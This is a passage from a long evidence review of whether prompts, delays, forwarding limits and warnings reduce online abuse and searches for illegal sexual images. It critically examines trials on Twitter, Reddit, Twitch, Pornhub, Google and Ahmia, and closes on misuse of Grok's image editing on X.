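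The trial enrolled 97,616 people in 33 communities in the summer of 2023 and followed each of them for 28 days. Users with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number that stayed up was 5.8% higher. By subtraction, the number that Reddit or its moderators removed fell by 27%, from about 30,200 to 22,000. Other users' reports fell by 9.4%.

These effects look larger than Twitter's, but most of them have little to do with abuse. Someone who forgets a question mark will usually add it when asked, but someone who wants to insult a stranger generally knows that the rules forbid it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say that the feature works mainly on people who break rules in good faith, and that its messages may even help people acting in bad faith get around a rule. Removals by human moderators didn't fall, which is what one would expect if some users gave up while others learned to get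 past the automatic filters.

Newcomers to a community benefited no more from the feature than people who had visited it recently, although the newcomers presumably knew less about the rules. This doesn't fit the idea that the feature simply teaches people the rules. Perhaps recent visitors don't read them either.

The fall in submitted posts on Reddit also limits what we can conclude from Twitter's steady total. Twitter's prompt appeared on about two replies per user in six weeks and always let people continue. Reddit's feature checked every draft and sometimes blocked it, and it discouraged people from posting. Two of the four researchers worked at Reddit at the time of the study.

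In a smaller experiment, reported in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to encourage humility rather than discourage insults. They nudged people discussing contentious political topics to acknowledge the limits of their knowledge. Participants' posts became humbler on average, and they posted as often as before.

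This experiment adds some support for intervening before a post goes up, but it took place in a laboratory and didn't measure abuse. The researchers also used the same classifier for the nudge and for scoring the results, so, as in Twitter's trial, people may have learned to satisfy the classifier without otherwise changing much. In D'Alonzo and colleagues' checks, the classifier labelled around 40% of humble posts, and a similar share of arrogant ones, as neutral. Such errors would tend to hide a real effect, so the true improvement may be larger than the measured one.

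### What companies report

Companies usually publish the share of people who change a comment after seeing a prompt. OpenWeb, which provides comment sections for news sites, tested prompts on nearly half a million comments from 50,000 users (Simon, *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions*). Nearly 30% of the people who saw a prompt modified their comment (Inquirer Technology, *Can artificial intelligence encourage good behavior among internet users?*, 2020). According to MediaPost, a Nextdoor reminder about civility in election posts led people to edit or withhold a post nearly 30% of the time.

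These figures are believable because they are close to Twitter's, where users revised or cancelled 31% of prompted replies. But they probably overstate the fall in abuse as much as Twitter's figure does.

Nextdoor made a bolder claim for an earlier feature, the Kindness Reminder. In *Announcing Our New Feature to Promote Kindness in Neighborhoods* (2019), the company said that one in five people who saw the reminder edited their comment, "resulting in 20% fewer negative comments". The two figures match only if every edit turned a negative comment into an acceptable one. If edits on Nextdoor were no better than those on Twitter, about 7% of the comments that triggered the reminder became inoffensive.

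Nextdoor also said that the reminder appeared less and less often in the areas testing it. Neighbours may have become kinder, a local argument may have ended, or people may have learned which words to avoid. Without a control group, there is no way to tell. Grüning and Katsaros complain that most public evidence about features like these comes from corporate blog posts and press interviews that give few experimental details.

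## Do delays, limits and extra steps work, and which part of them?

Delays, limits and extra steps usually make people do less of whatever they slow down. It is much less clear whether they reduce abuse, because most of the field evidence concerns spam, rumours or habits. The clearest result on hateful behaviour comes from Reddit, where a barrier to entering two communities kept many newcomers out but didn't make the people inside less hateful.

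### Slow mode

Slow mode makes each user in a chat wait a set number of seconds between messages. It is probably the purest delay in wide use, since it doesn't comment on the user's words or offer a chance to cancel the message. On Twitch, a live video site, a channel's owner or moderators can switch it on in that channel's chatroom.

Seering, Kraut and Dabbish (2017), in *Shaping Pro and Anti-Social Behavior on Twitch Through Moderation and Example-Setting*, collected about 21 million messages from roughly 600 English-language channels in March 2016. They found 168 times when someone switched on slow mode, and compared the 20 messages before each one with the 20 after. Spam fell by 14.3%, or about half a message in 20. Questions and smiles, which they used as examples of neutral and friendly behaviour, didn't change significantly.

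In the study, a message counted as spam if it had many capital letters, symbols or emotes (Twitch's small pictures). An insult in lower case wouldn't count, and some channels welcome such spam, so the result is weak evidence about harassment.

Even the fall in spam may not be due to slow mode. The published figures imply that about 18% of messages were spam just before the switch, compared with 14.8% in the whole dataset. Moderators presumably turn slow mode on when spam increases, and these increases often subside by themselves. A return to the average would have produced a slightly larger fall than the one observed. But 20 messages take longer to arrive in slow mode, so the spam that viewers saw per minute may have fallen by much more than 14%.

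Subscriber-only mode, which let only people who paid the channel about $5 a month write, had a somewhat larger effect, and spam fell by 22.7%. This is an access condition like the fee that X later charged for Grok's image tool. Bans discouraged imitation by showing everyone in the chat what was unwelcome, whereas slow mode restricts messages regardless of their content. The ten messages after an unpunished spam message contained 46.7% more spam than usual, compared with 13.1% more after one that led to a ban.

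A little evidence suggests that slow mode can also change what people write. In *Key to Kindness*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) describe a study by Masrani and colleagues that used slow mode on Discord, a chat platform, to try to reduce polarisation. Participants could send only one message every two minutes. They found this frustrating but wrote more thoughtful messages.

### Forwarding limits

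WhatsApp extended its limit of five chats per forward to users worldwide in January 2019, and later said that forwards had fallen by 25%. In April 2020, it limited users to one chat at a time when forwarding a message that had gone through a chain of at least five forwards. Within weeks, WhatsApp reported that the number of these "highly forwarded" messages had fallen by 70%.

The only figures for either change come from the company itself, and outsiders can't easily check them because WhatsApp encrypts messages. The company also published no comparison group, and the stricter limit came early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when people were probably forwarding more than usual.

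Forwarding can fall by 70% without anyone deciding against forwarding a message. Someone who used to send each message to three or four chats at once, and now sends it to one, has cut their total by about that much. The reduction is still useful if the aim is to slow a rumour.

In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), Melo, Vieira and colleagues modelled how messages spread, using data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They found that forwarding limits delayed the spread considerably but couldn't stop highly viral content. Jahn and colleagues cite another model, in which capping forwards raises the ratio of true to false messages. However, that model assumes that messages change a little each time someone passes them on, as gossip does, whereas a fake nude stays the same when people forward it.

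Forwarding limits seem poorly suited to preventing abuse aimed at one person. An abuser who wants to humiliate a colleague with a picture may need to send it only to her partner, her parents and her employer, which a limit of five allows. The limit protects her more if the picture starts to spread among strangers.

### Extra steps before sharing

In June 2020 Twitter began asking people whether they wanted to read an article before retweeting it, if they hadn't already opened it. That September, it said that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that the number who opened an article before retweeting it had risen by 33%. Some people then decided not to retweet, but Twitter didn't say how many.

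These are again the company's own figures, with no starting rates or details of a control group. The prompt seems to have got people to read more, which may protect them from a misleading headline. The figures don't measure abuse, and someone who shares an article to mock the person in it has no obvious reason to stop after reading it.

Twitter reported a less favorable result when it tried to get people to comment on what they retweeted. Around the 2020 US election, anyone who tapped "retweet" first saw a comment box, which they could leave empty. By Twitter's count, retweets and quote tweets (retweets with a comment) together fell by 20%. Quote tweets increased, but 45% of the additional ones contained only a one-word affirmation. Twitter abandoned the change in December.

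If these figures are right, a single extra tap cut sharing by about a fifth, a large effect for such a small obstacle, but didn't make people noticeably more thoughtful. Jahn and colleagues' simulation predicts roughly this result when users learn nothing from the friction. Sharing was measured during an election, which is an unusual time, so the effect at other times could be quite different.

Controlled experiments on misinformation have also found that some extra steps are more selective than others. *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, published in the *HKS Misinformation Review*, found that people who had to explain why a headline was true or false were less willing to share false headlines, but no less willing to share true ones. *Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation* found that a more forceful intervention reduced people's willingness to share both false information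 and true, innocuous information.

Experiments like these can show how much an extra step reduces sharing, and whether it reduces sharing of false headlines more than true ones. They are weaker evidence about abuse, because people rarely insult someone by accident, whereas they often share false headlines without realizing it. The experiments also asked people what they would share, and someone who has just explained why a headline is false may be embarrassed to say they would share it. The first experiment didn't test waiting alone, because participants spent the pause on a task that could itself have changed their minds.

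### Barriers at the entrance

Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist community with over 250,000 subscribers, in September 2018. It did the same to r/The_Donald, a community of Donald Trump's supporters with over 750,000 subscribers, in June 2019. Anyone who visited either community then saw a page warning of highly offensive content and had to choose whether to go in. Reddit also removed both communities from its search results, its recommendations and the feeds of people who hadn't subscribed.

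*Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* compares the six months before each quarantine with the six months after, allowing for trends already under way.

| Change after the quarantine | r/TheRedPill | r/The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| New users posting | −79.5% | −58.2% |
| Total posts | −52.4% | +3.7% |
| Rate of misogynistic or racist terms | No significant change | No significant change |

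Newcomers mostly stayed away, although a warning can make a forbidden place more attractive. The researchers counted people as new if they hadn't posted since the study's records began, about a month before the first period analysed, so some "newcomers" were probably returning members.

The quarantines may have caused only part of the drop in newcomers. For each quarantined community, the researchers chose 100 others where many of its members also posted. The number of newcomers to these communities also fell, by an average of about 32% in one set and 41% in the other. (The paper gives both sets the same label, so it isn't clear which is which.) If these falls reflect a general trend, the quarantine itself reduced newcomers by about 65% to 70% at r/TheRedPill, and by only 29% to 39% at r/The_Donald. But the researchers think the quarantines may also have discouraged people from posting in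 the related communities, in which case these adjusted figures are too low.

**Existing members** posted half as much at r/TheRedPill after the quarantine and slightly more at r/The_Donald, though that increase could have been due to chance. Neither community became more civil. Reddit had told r/TheRedPill's moderators that the community could leave quarantine if it showed a sustained reduction in misogyny, but the offer had no visible effect on the language people used. Reddit banned r/The_Donald in June 2020.

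The table's last row shows how often the terms appeared relative to the amount of posting. r/TheRedPill had half as many posts with the same rate of misogynistic terms, so the total amount of misogyny fell by roughly half, at least in that community. On r/The_Donald, the total amount of racism hardly changed.

The study can't separate the effect of the warning page from that of removing the community from search and feeds. The removal seems the more likely cause of the drop in newcomers, because people can't join a community they never come across, whereas existing members already knew where to go and still saw posts in their own feeds. If so, the quarantine worked on newcomers largely by hiding the community, and it is weaker evidence than it seems about the effect of a click-through page.

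*AppealMod* (2023), a smaller study on Reddit, tested an extra step for users who were already angry. They had to complete a form before moderators would consider their appeal. About 13% of initial appeals were toxic, compared with 2.3% of answers on the form. The angriest users may have given up, or specific questions may give people less opportunity to swear.

There is no sign that the form made people more polite once they were talking to a moderator. Ten of 207 messages were toxic in the group with the form, and 12 of 326 in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appeals succeeded about equally often in both groups. A form like this can spare moderators some abuse without obviously hurting people who have a good case.

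### The wait, the message or the chance to cancel

Most prompts, including Twitter's, combine a pause, a message and a chance to back out. Two experiments have tried to separate the effects of these parts, but neither was a field trial of friction against abuse.

*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) studies an app that people install to break the habit of opening other apps, such as social media. When the user taps one of these apps, one sec shows a message that encourages them to think, makes them wait briefly and offers to close the app.

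In a six-week field study of 280 users of the app one sec, people backed out of 36% of their attempts to open another app. After six weeks, they also made 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Together, these changes reduced actual openings by 57%. The study had no control group, and participants had presumably installed one sec because they wanted to use their phones less. Riedel, who co-wrote the study, also developed one sec.

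The researchers then ran an online experiment with 500 people, who watched social media videos with different parts of the intervention. The option to dismiss a video reduced viewing the most. The wait also reduced viewing, but the message did not.

This is the best available evidence on which part works, and it favours the offer to cancel. That result makes sense for habits, because someone who has opened Instagram without thinking may be glad of an easy way out. It may also help explain why some Twitter users cancelled their replies, since Twitter's prompt had a delete button. But an angry person wants to send the insult, at least for the moment, and may ignore an offer to cancel. A message could also matter more for abuse than for phone use, because it may tell people something new about how others will see their words. Responses to Twitter's prompts weakened with repetition, whereas one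 sec's users tried to open their apps less and less often, so the two groups may have been quite different.

Warner and colleagues' own experiment deals more directly with abuse. They built a phone keyboard that detects toxic language and asked 575 adults in the UK to use it in imitation versions of WhatsApp and Twitter. Participants replied to six conversations designed to provoke them, such as a family quarrel. If a draft scored at least 60% on an automatic toxicity test, most participants saw a notice that it might be inappropriate, but a control group did not.

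The researchers showed the notice either while the person was typing or after they pressed "send". They made it stronger for some people by adding a 30-second lock. Including the toxicity score in the notice made no difference.

All the designs reduced toxicity. After a notice, the average toxicity score fell by 27 percentage points, and about 62% of flagged messages ended up below the threshold. Scores in the control group hardly changed.

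The 30-second lock helped only when it came after people had pressed "send", where messages were about 15 points less toxic with the lock than without it. During typing, the lock made no significant difference, and a notice shown then without a lock did about as well as a notice with a lock at "send". The weakest design was therefore a notice at "send" that people could dismiss at once, which is also the design most like Twitter's.

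The lock at "send" may have worked better because it disabled only the send button, so people could spend the 30 seconds rewriting. The lock during typing disabled the keyboard itself, so they could only wait. The paper doesn't discuss this explanation, but if it is right, a delay works better when the user can do something useful during it.

The experiment has several weaknesses as a guide to real platforms. Only 203 messages triggered a notice, or around 25 for each of the eight designs. People who received the notice while typing hadn't finished their message, and a half-written sentence can score as toxic even if the finished one is harmless. Some of the improvement in the typing groups might therefore have happened without the notice. Participants were replying to invented people, so an insult couldn't hurt anyone and nobody could provoke the sender further. They replied because researchers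 had asked them to, so the experiment doesn't measure how many would have decided to say nothing.

In interviews, some participants welcomed the wait, and one said that he would otherwise have "instantly pressed send". Others found the interruptions irritating, which is a problem for any delay aimed at angry people because it may make them angrier.

### How little tests a delay alone

No published field trial appears to have tested whether a compulsory wait, without a warning or an offer to cancel, reduces abuse on a social platform. The Twitch study comes closest, but it measured spam. According to Warner and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested a delay before posts on Facebook, but they were trying to help people avoid posts they would regret. Some users saw the benefit and others became annoyed.

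Recent work on delays against abuse relies on modelling. Verma, Islam and colleagues (*Queueing for Civility*, 2025) propose a queue that holds back comments likely to make a discussion too angry or fearful. They applied it to 15,000 interactions from political discussions on Reddit and estimated that it could reduce the spread of hate speech and anger by up to 15% while delaying only 4% of comments, for an average of 47 seconds.

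The researchers made this estimate from comments that people had already posted without a delay, so it can't show whether people would calm down, reconsider or find a way round the queue if they had to wait. In an accompanying survey, 93.3% of participants thought the queue would help to calm discussions, but those who often felt frustrated on social media expected the delay to frustrate them too. The queue might also hold back their comments most often.

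It is also unclear how long a delay should be. *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024) tested how long people should reflect before posting a short opinion, in an experiment with 100 people. It found an optimal time, and extra time mainly helped people who would otherwise have taken less than that. The finding is about the quality of arguments, and the best delay for discouraging insults could be very different.

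Better evidence that waiting alone can prevent harm comes from outside the internet. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin compared US states as their laws changed and found that handgun waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17% (*Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, 2017). But those waits typically last several days, long enough for many quarrels to end. A platform that delayed an angry reply by 47 seconds would need people to cool off much faster.

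## Do warnings stop people who seek or share illegal sexual images?

Warnings stop some people who seek illegal sexual images, at least for the moment. In three Australian trials, a warning about the law or the police cut the share of people who tried to enter a dubious pornography site by a quarter to a half. This effect was far larger than that of Twitter's prompt on insults, but the trials were small and counted clicks on a decoy page. Pornhub, Google and a dark-web search engine called Ahmia have since shown warnings on millions of real searches, but the published studies of these warnings don't compare a warning with no warning.

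Most of this research concerns child sexual abuse material, meaning images or videos that sexualise children. Looking for it is much more serious than writing a rude reply, so it is a harder test of whether a warning can change someone's mind.

### Decoy websites

Researchers can't offer people illegal images, so Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, used "barely legal" pornography, which shows adults who look younger, as a legal stand-in for child abuse material. They built a working fitness website, GetFit, as a decoy, drew young Australian men to it with social media adverts, and placed an advert for the pornography on the site.

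Between November 2017 and April 2019, 419 people clicked on that advert. The software sent 100 of them straight to the front page of a fake pornography site and showed the rest one of four full-screen warnings first. Anyone who reached the front page could click "enter" or "exit". Those who clicked "enter" learned that the site was down for maintenance.

All four warnings began by saying that the women were just above legal age but might look younger. The next sentence varied, and CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of crime-prevention programmes, gives the wording. One warning said "Police may obtain IP addresses to track users" and another "Viewing this material may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest". The other two made claims about what health professionals believed, one that the material might lead viewers to become aroused by children and the other that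 the women shown might suffer long-term distress.

In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) report a later trial with the same kind of decoy. They compared deterrent messages with therapeutic ones, which encourage people to consider anonymous help, on 474 people. They also found that adding a picture didn't make the message stronger. The table combines the two trials, with some percentages calculated from the published odds ratios.

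| Message | Tried to enter the site |
|---|---|
| No warning | 73% |
| Harm to viewers or to the women shown (two messages) | 62% or less |
| Police can trace users | 51% |
| Possible illegality and arrest | 48% |
| Therapeutic, with a picture | 47% |
| Therapeutic, text only | 40% |
| Deterrent, with a picture | 35% |

The people in these trials didn't know anyone was watching, so they had no reason to behave well for the researchers. This is an advantage over Warner and colleagues' keyboard experiment, in which volunteers replied to invented quarrels.

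The two trials may not be independent. Both had a control group of 100, and the odds ratios in the later trial imply that 73 of those people tried to enter, the same number as in the first. If the researchers used one control group twice, every comparison in the table depends on how those 100 people behaved. With a group that size, the true rate without a warning could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%, but even 64% is well above most of the rates with a warning.

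Nobody saw a blank page with a "continue" button, so part of the effect may come from the interruption and the extra click. The harm warnings offer a rough test of this because they added the same screen and click. Their effect was too small to be statistically reliable, which suggests that mentioning the law or the police made the other warnings more effective. But the 14-point gap between the strongest and weakest warnings in the first trial could be due to chance.

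### The site that asked for a picture

Of these studies, the second decoy trial tested the behaviour closest to making an intimate image of someone else. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, advertised a fake site that promised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The advert, which read "upload your sexiest real pic, free instant access", ran on GetFit from August 2019 to March 2020. It attracted 528 people, probably almost all of them Australian men aged 18 to 32.

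The other two decoys offered something to look at, but this one asked the visitor to do something to a particular woman, probably someone he knew, who was not there to object. A man who puts a colleague's photo into an image tool is in much the same position. He already has the picture, he gets something he wants for misusing it, and the woman may never find out who did it.

The warning read "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18". It carried the endorsement of Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, and filled the screen until the visitor dismissed it. One group saw only the text, and another also saw a nine-second animation of a man uploading a picture and being arrested.

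| | No warning | Text | Text and animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the advert | 102 | 177 | 249 |
| Reached the site's front page | 96 | 98 | 117 |
| Clicked "enter" | 61 (60%) | 76 (43%) | 94 (38%) |

Both warnings reduced attempts to enter, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The text warning reduced attempts by 17 percentage points, and the true effect is probably between 5 and 29 points.

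The figures for each screen also show that counting everyone who leaves at a warning overstates its effect. Of the 177 people who saw the text, 79 (45%) left at that point, but many people in the control group also left at the front page without entering. If the 177 had behaved like the control group, about 106 of them would have entered, compared with the 76 who did. So the warning stopped about 30 people, and most of the other 49 who left would have gone no further anyway. Of those who clicked past the text, 78% entered, compared with 64% of the people who reached the front page without seeing a warning, presumably because the less committed had already gone.

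The group sizes are worrying because software that gave everyone an equal chance of joining each group would almost never put only 102 of 528 people in one of them. Prichard and colleagues attribute the imbalance to their randomisation algorithm, which doesn't guarantee equal groups, but that doesn't explain a gap this large. The software may have been more likely to put people in the warning groups, which would be harmless. Or it may have failed to record some people in the control group, and if most of them had left quickly, the warning would look more effective than it was.

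The warning also didn't quite fit the act, because it mentioned only people who look under 18. A man with a picture of his adult ex-girlfriend could reasonably have decided that it didn't apply to him. Some visitors were probably just curious about the pornography and left because they feared the site contained images of children. Prichard and colleagues accept this, but argue that keeping curious people away still helps, since nobody can upload a picture to a site they never enter. They expect a warning about crimes against adults to work better on people who might share images of adults, which is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

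The trial measured clicks on "enter", and no one uploaded anything. Some of the people who clicked might have stopped when prompted for a file.

The researchers wanted the results to apply to teenagers too, although they couldn't recruit anyone under 18. They see no reason why 15-to-17-year-olds would respond differently to a simple statement of the law. However, in a 2011 study by Zaikina-Montgomery, adolescents rated a warning that "police may be called" as less effective than adults did, possibly because they knew enough about technology to doubt it.

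CrimeSolutions rates this kind of warning "Effective", its label for programmes that are likely to achieve their intended outcome. It based the rating on one warning from each of the first two trials. The rating seems generous, because the warnings are intended to reduce viewing of child sexual abuse material, which neither trial could measure.

### Pornhub's warning and chatbot

In the UK, Pornhub showed a warning page to people who searched for terms linked to child abuse. The page said that such material was illegal, linked to a support service and offered a chatbot called reThink, which told people where to find help. Scanlan and colleagues found that 82% of the 2.8 million users who saw the warning didn't make another such search in the same session, according to *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026).

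The published Pornhub result doesn't include how many users would have stopped without a warning. In the decoy trial with the pictures, 40% of people stopped even though they saw no warning. The Pornhub warning could have changed the behaviour of 7% of users if 75% would have stopped anyway, or 52% if only 30% would have, and the published result is consistent with both.

Pornhub also showed people the warning instead of search results, so repeating the search had little point. People who gave up may have taken the warning seriously, or may have seen that the site wouldn't give them what they wanted. Most users stayed on Pornhub and watched legal videos, according to *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that the warning didn't frighten them much, although it may still have stopped them.

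The remaining 18%, about half a million users, searched again for similar terms in the same session after a page had told them that the material was illegal. Some may not have been looking for illegal material, since search terms alone triggered the warning. But if even a modest share were, many people ignored the warning immediately.

Searches for abuse material also declined over the course of the evaluation, though users may simply have learned which words set off the warning.

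### Google's change of message

Since 2013, Google has shown a box above the results of searches for child abuse material. In the months before February 2025, the box appeared about 20 million times a month, including on some searches by people who were only following the news. It carried a warning that the material was illegal and directed people to hotlines for reporting it. On 12 February 2025, Google switched several countries to a new version that put offers of anonymous, confidential help first and kept the warning about the law.

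Umbach and colleagues measured how often people who had made one such search made another in the same session. They compared nine countries that got the new box with five that had never had one, across about 1.07 million sampled sessions from January to May 2025. The new box reduced the rate of repeat searches by 3.8 percentage points, with a likely range of 2.6 to 5.0.

The 3.8 points measure the benefit of the new message over the old one, rather than the benefit of having a warning at all. Although the comparison countries had no box, this is a difference-in-differences comparison, and the nine countries had a warning both before and after the switch. The total effect of showing a box could be much larger, or close to 3.8 points if the old box did very little.

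The main results also don't give the starting rate, so the relative size of the effect is hard to judge. A fall from 40% to 36.2% would be slight, but a fall from 10% to 6.2% would remove more than a third of repeat searches. The absolute effect is considerable either way. The sample covered roughly a tenth of sessions, so the new box may have prevented repeat searches in around 200,000 sessions over 14 weeks.

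The estimate is less certain than its narrow range implies. Google had only three weeks of data from before the change, which is a short time to check that the two groups of countries were moving in parallel. When the researchers compared languages within the same countries, the trends were not parallel and they had to abandon the analysis. A comparison limited to Europe worked, and gave a larger fall of 5.6 points. The main effect took about two weeks to become statistically significant, which is a little odd because a new message should affect people from the first day. Perhaps some people needed to see the message several times.

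A news story in Denmark probably hid part of the new box's effect. In March 2025, Danish police arrested a former politician over child abuse material. Many Danes then looked up the story, typically with a single search that Google's system wrongly classified as an attempt to find the material. These single searches lowered the rate of repeat searches in the comparison countries, which made the new box look less effective.

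A session lasted at most a day or so. Umbach and colleagues point out that someone who gave up after seeing the message looks the same in Google's data as someone who closed the window and opened Tor, the anonymous network that hosts most of the "dark web". They recommend that companies introduce future messages through randomised trials. Three of the researchers work at Google, so the company evidently had staff who could have designed such a trial.

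Few people took up the offer of help. About 0.73% of sessions in the sample, or some 5,000, included a click on one of the help buttons. In the UK, where the old box already had a help button, clicks rose from 0.5% of sessions to 1.7%. Visits to the British helpline's website also rose by about 33 a day, and visits to the German one by about 58, though the German figure is very uncertain.

### Ahmia's nine messages

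Ahmia is a search engine for Tor sites. It blocks searches that contain any of 1,281 banned terms and shows a page offering help instead of results. Ó Ciardha and colleagues tested nine messages for that page over 70 days from September 2025. Ahmia showed one message per day in rotation, except on every tenth day, when it picked a message at random for each search.

The share of these pages that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.73% before the trial to 15.67% during it. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because there were over 3 million warnings across the trial and the 70 days before it.

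Only part of the increase can be attributed to the new wording, because Ahmia redesigned the page at the same time. The old page had several stacked panels, including a survey invitation, and the new one put a single self-help programme at the top. One of the nine messages was a neutral description of the programme. On the random days, 12.17% of the pages with that message led to a click. So about half of the increase came without persuasive wording, and most of that half was probably due to the layout.

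The random days are the strongest part of the study, because differences between days can't explain the results. All eight persuasive messages beat the neutral one. The best said that searching for and viewing such images adds to the harm that children suffer, and about a fifth of the people who saw it clicked. (Strictly, a fifth of the warnings led to a click, since Ahmia doesn't track individuals and one person may have seen many warnings.)

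People who click a help link may still continue searching. The share of searches that triggered a warning didn't detectably change when the new messages were introduced, and it didn't differ between messages, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall. Even so, *Preventive Pathways* is an ambitious title for the report on the same trial published in June 2026 by Protect Children, a Finnish organisation that employs two of the researchers. Its subtitle presents the report as an explanation of how warnings "interrupt and prevent online child sexual abuse at scale".

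Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that earlier measures may have left little room for improvement. Searches for abuse material on Ahmia fell by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, while total searches doubled. But Ahmia was blocking results as well as offering help during those years, and people may have learned that they wouldn't find the material there.

The block also helps to explain why clicks were so much more common on Ahmia than on Google. People on Google who ignored the box still had a page of ordinary results, mostly news and educational links, while people on Ahmia had little else to click. The Google rate also counts sessions, while the Ahmia rate counts individual warnings.

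### Threats, harm and offers of help

The findings on wording seem to conflict. Legal warnings did best and harm warnings worst in the first decoy trial, but a harm warning did best on Ahmia.

Much of the disagreement arises because the decoy trials counted people who left, while the Ahmia study counted clicks on a link to help. Someone who fears arrest has a good reason to close the page but no particular reason to start a self-help programme. The threat of arrest is also less believable on Tor, where the police have much more trouble tracing users. Even so, the legal messages on Ahmia drew more clicks than those about the searcher's own shame and anxiety.

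The harm messages were also very different. On Ahmia they described the sexual abuse of children, a harm hardly anyone would dispute. In the decoy trial they said that adult performers in legal pornography might suffer distress, or that viewers might change for the worse, and readers may not have believed them. The weak result is therefore poor evidence that harm warnings don't work. A warning about how a fake nude affects a real classmate might do better.

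Asking people which message would work is a poor substitute for a trial. In another study by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, participants who ranked possible warnings thought messages about relieving distress and taking control would be best at getting people to seek help. On Ahmia, however, messages about distress produced the fewest clicks of the four themes.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that the therapeutic messages in the third decoy trial, which contained no threats, reduced attempts to enter by about as much as the legal warnings in the first trial. One explanation is that readers can infer from any message about getting help with a sexual interest in children what kind of site they are about to enter. A platform that wants to discourage people may be able to threaten them and offer help at the same time, as Google's new box does.

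### People who have already decided

Many people who look for child abuse material say they want to stop. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* includes an anonymous survey of 11,470 people who had searched for it on Tor. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 48% wanted to stop and 62% had tried to, but only 14% had sought help. About half said that they had first seen such material by accident. People who answer a survey about getting help are probably more troubled by their behaviour than people who close it, so the figures for all searchers may be lower. But even if only a quarter of the people who read a warning want to stop, it could still influence some of them.

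It is much less clear whether people who make sexual images of an acquaintance feel the same way. Some may see it as a joke and find no reason to stop, while others may never have considered that it could be a crime. A legal warning could surprise the second group more than people searching for child abuse material, who almost certainly know it is illegal.

Interviews with people whom police had caught are more discouraging. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants said they had never seen a warning, and those who had seen one didn't find it effective. One recalled a message about illegal images and added, "I carried on." These interviews can't show how often warnings work, because people whom a warning stopped early are less likely to be arrested and interviewed.

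A trial on a Japanese social platform compared warned and unwarned users, though it dealt with grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust for sexual purposes. In 2022 Pigg Party, an app where mostly young users chat through avatars, began ranking its users each day by their risk of breaking its grooming rules or being targeted by someone who did. It sent a message to as many as 200 of the riskiest users a day and sent none to a similar control group. By the end, each group had about 12,800 people. The message said that the way they were playing might get them into trouble, and told them not to ask for contact details, arrange to meet or send pictures of themselves.

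Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025), in *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users*, found that women who got the message broke the rules less often and were less often targets, and that the effect lasted for 12 weeks. It had little effect on men. (The data recorded the gender of each avatar, which usually matched the player's.)

This result casts doubt on whether warnings deter abusers. A girl who sends a photo of herself to a man who has manipulated her has also broken Pigg Party's rules, so many of the women whose behaviour improved may have been potential victims. The message probably did more to protect people at risk than to dissuade those who meant harm. However, the company kept the message gentle to avoid accusing anyone who hadn't yet done anything wrong, and a blunter one might have affected more men.

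### Searches for intimate images of adults

Researchers have paid much less attention to people who search for nonconsensual intimate images of adults. Rao and Thakur (2025), in *Think Twice Before You Search*, examine how platforms and search engines could design warnings for these searches, including searches for AI-generated images. They argue that searching deserves more study because it can lead people to share or create these images, or to see them as normal. Their report came from a working group of technology companies, survivor support groups and digital rights experts.

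The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Releases New Reports Geared Towards Online Safety* (2025) describes deterrence messaging as a method platforms have already used successfully on other kinds of content. The decoy trials give this some support, but the evidence may not transfer easily. Nearly everyone knows that child abuse material is illegal and regards it with horror, so a warning can draw on both fear and shame. Searching for a celebrity's leaked photos carries less stigma, and in many places looking at them is not a crime, so threatening those users with arrest would often be an empty threat.

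A warning would be more forceful where asking a tool for an illegal sexual image is itself an offence, as in England and Wales. Telling users that the request is an offence is a more specific threat than any used in the decoy trials, but no published field trial appears to have tested it.

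## Which kinds of friction carry over from posting to generating

Rate limits and a separate step before publication probably carry over best from posting to generating, because they affect even people who have no doubts about what they are doing. Prompts that make angry people think again should also work when someone uses a generative feature in a public quarrel, but probably not when someone is playing with an image tool alone. These are inferences, because no published field trial appears to have tested friction against misuse inside a generative feature. A study of Grok on X provides the best evidence of the misuse such friction would have to address.

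### Four steps become one

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe the four steps that making and spreading a fake intimate image used to take. The abuser had to find a tool, such as a nudification app, get and upload a picture of the person, generate the fake in private, and post it somewhere else if he wanted other people to see it. On X, he can do all of this by replying to someone's photo and telling Grok what to change. The tool is in the app, the photo is already in the thread, and Grok posts the result publicly in its reply.

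Each of the old steps took the abuser some effort, so adding friction can be seen as restoring part of that effort. A fee or an identity check makes the tool harder to get, and a consent step makes another person's picture harder to use. Delays and rate limits slow generation. A separate publishing step restores the gap between making an image and showing it to people.

This is a helpful way to think about friction, but it doesn't show how effective friction would be. Fontana and colleagues didn't measure how many people each step used to deter, and some steps had already become easy before Grok could edit photos. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the US child-safety organisation Thorn, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. Only 24 said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. About 70% of those 24 had downloaded a tool from their device's app store, though the figure is rough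 because the group is so small.

### What people asked Grok for

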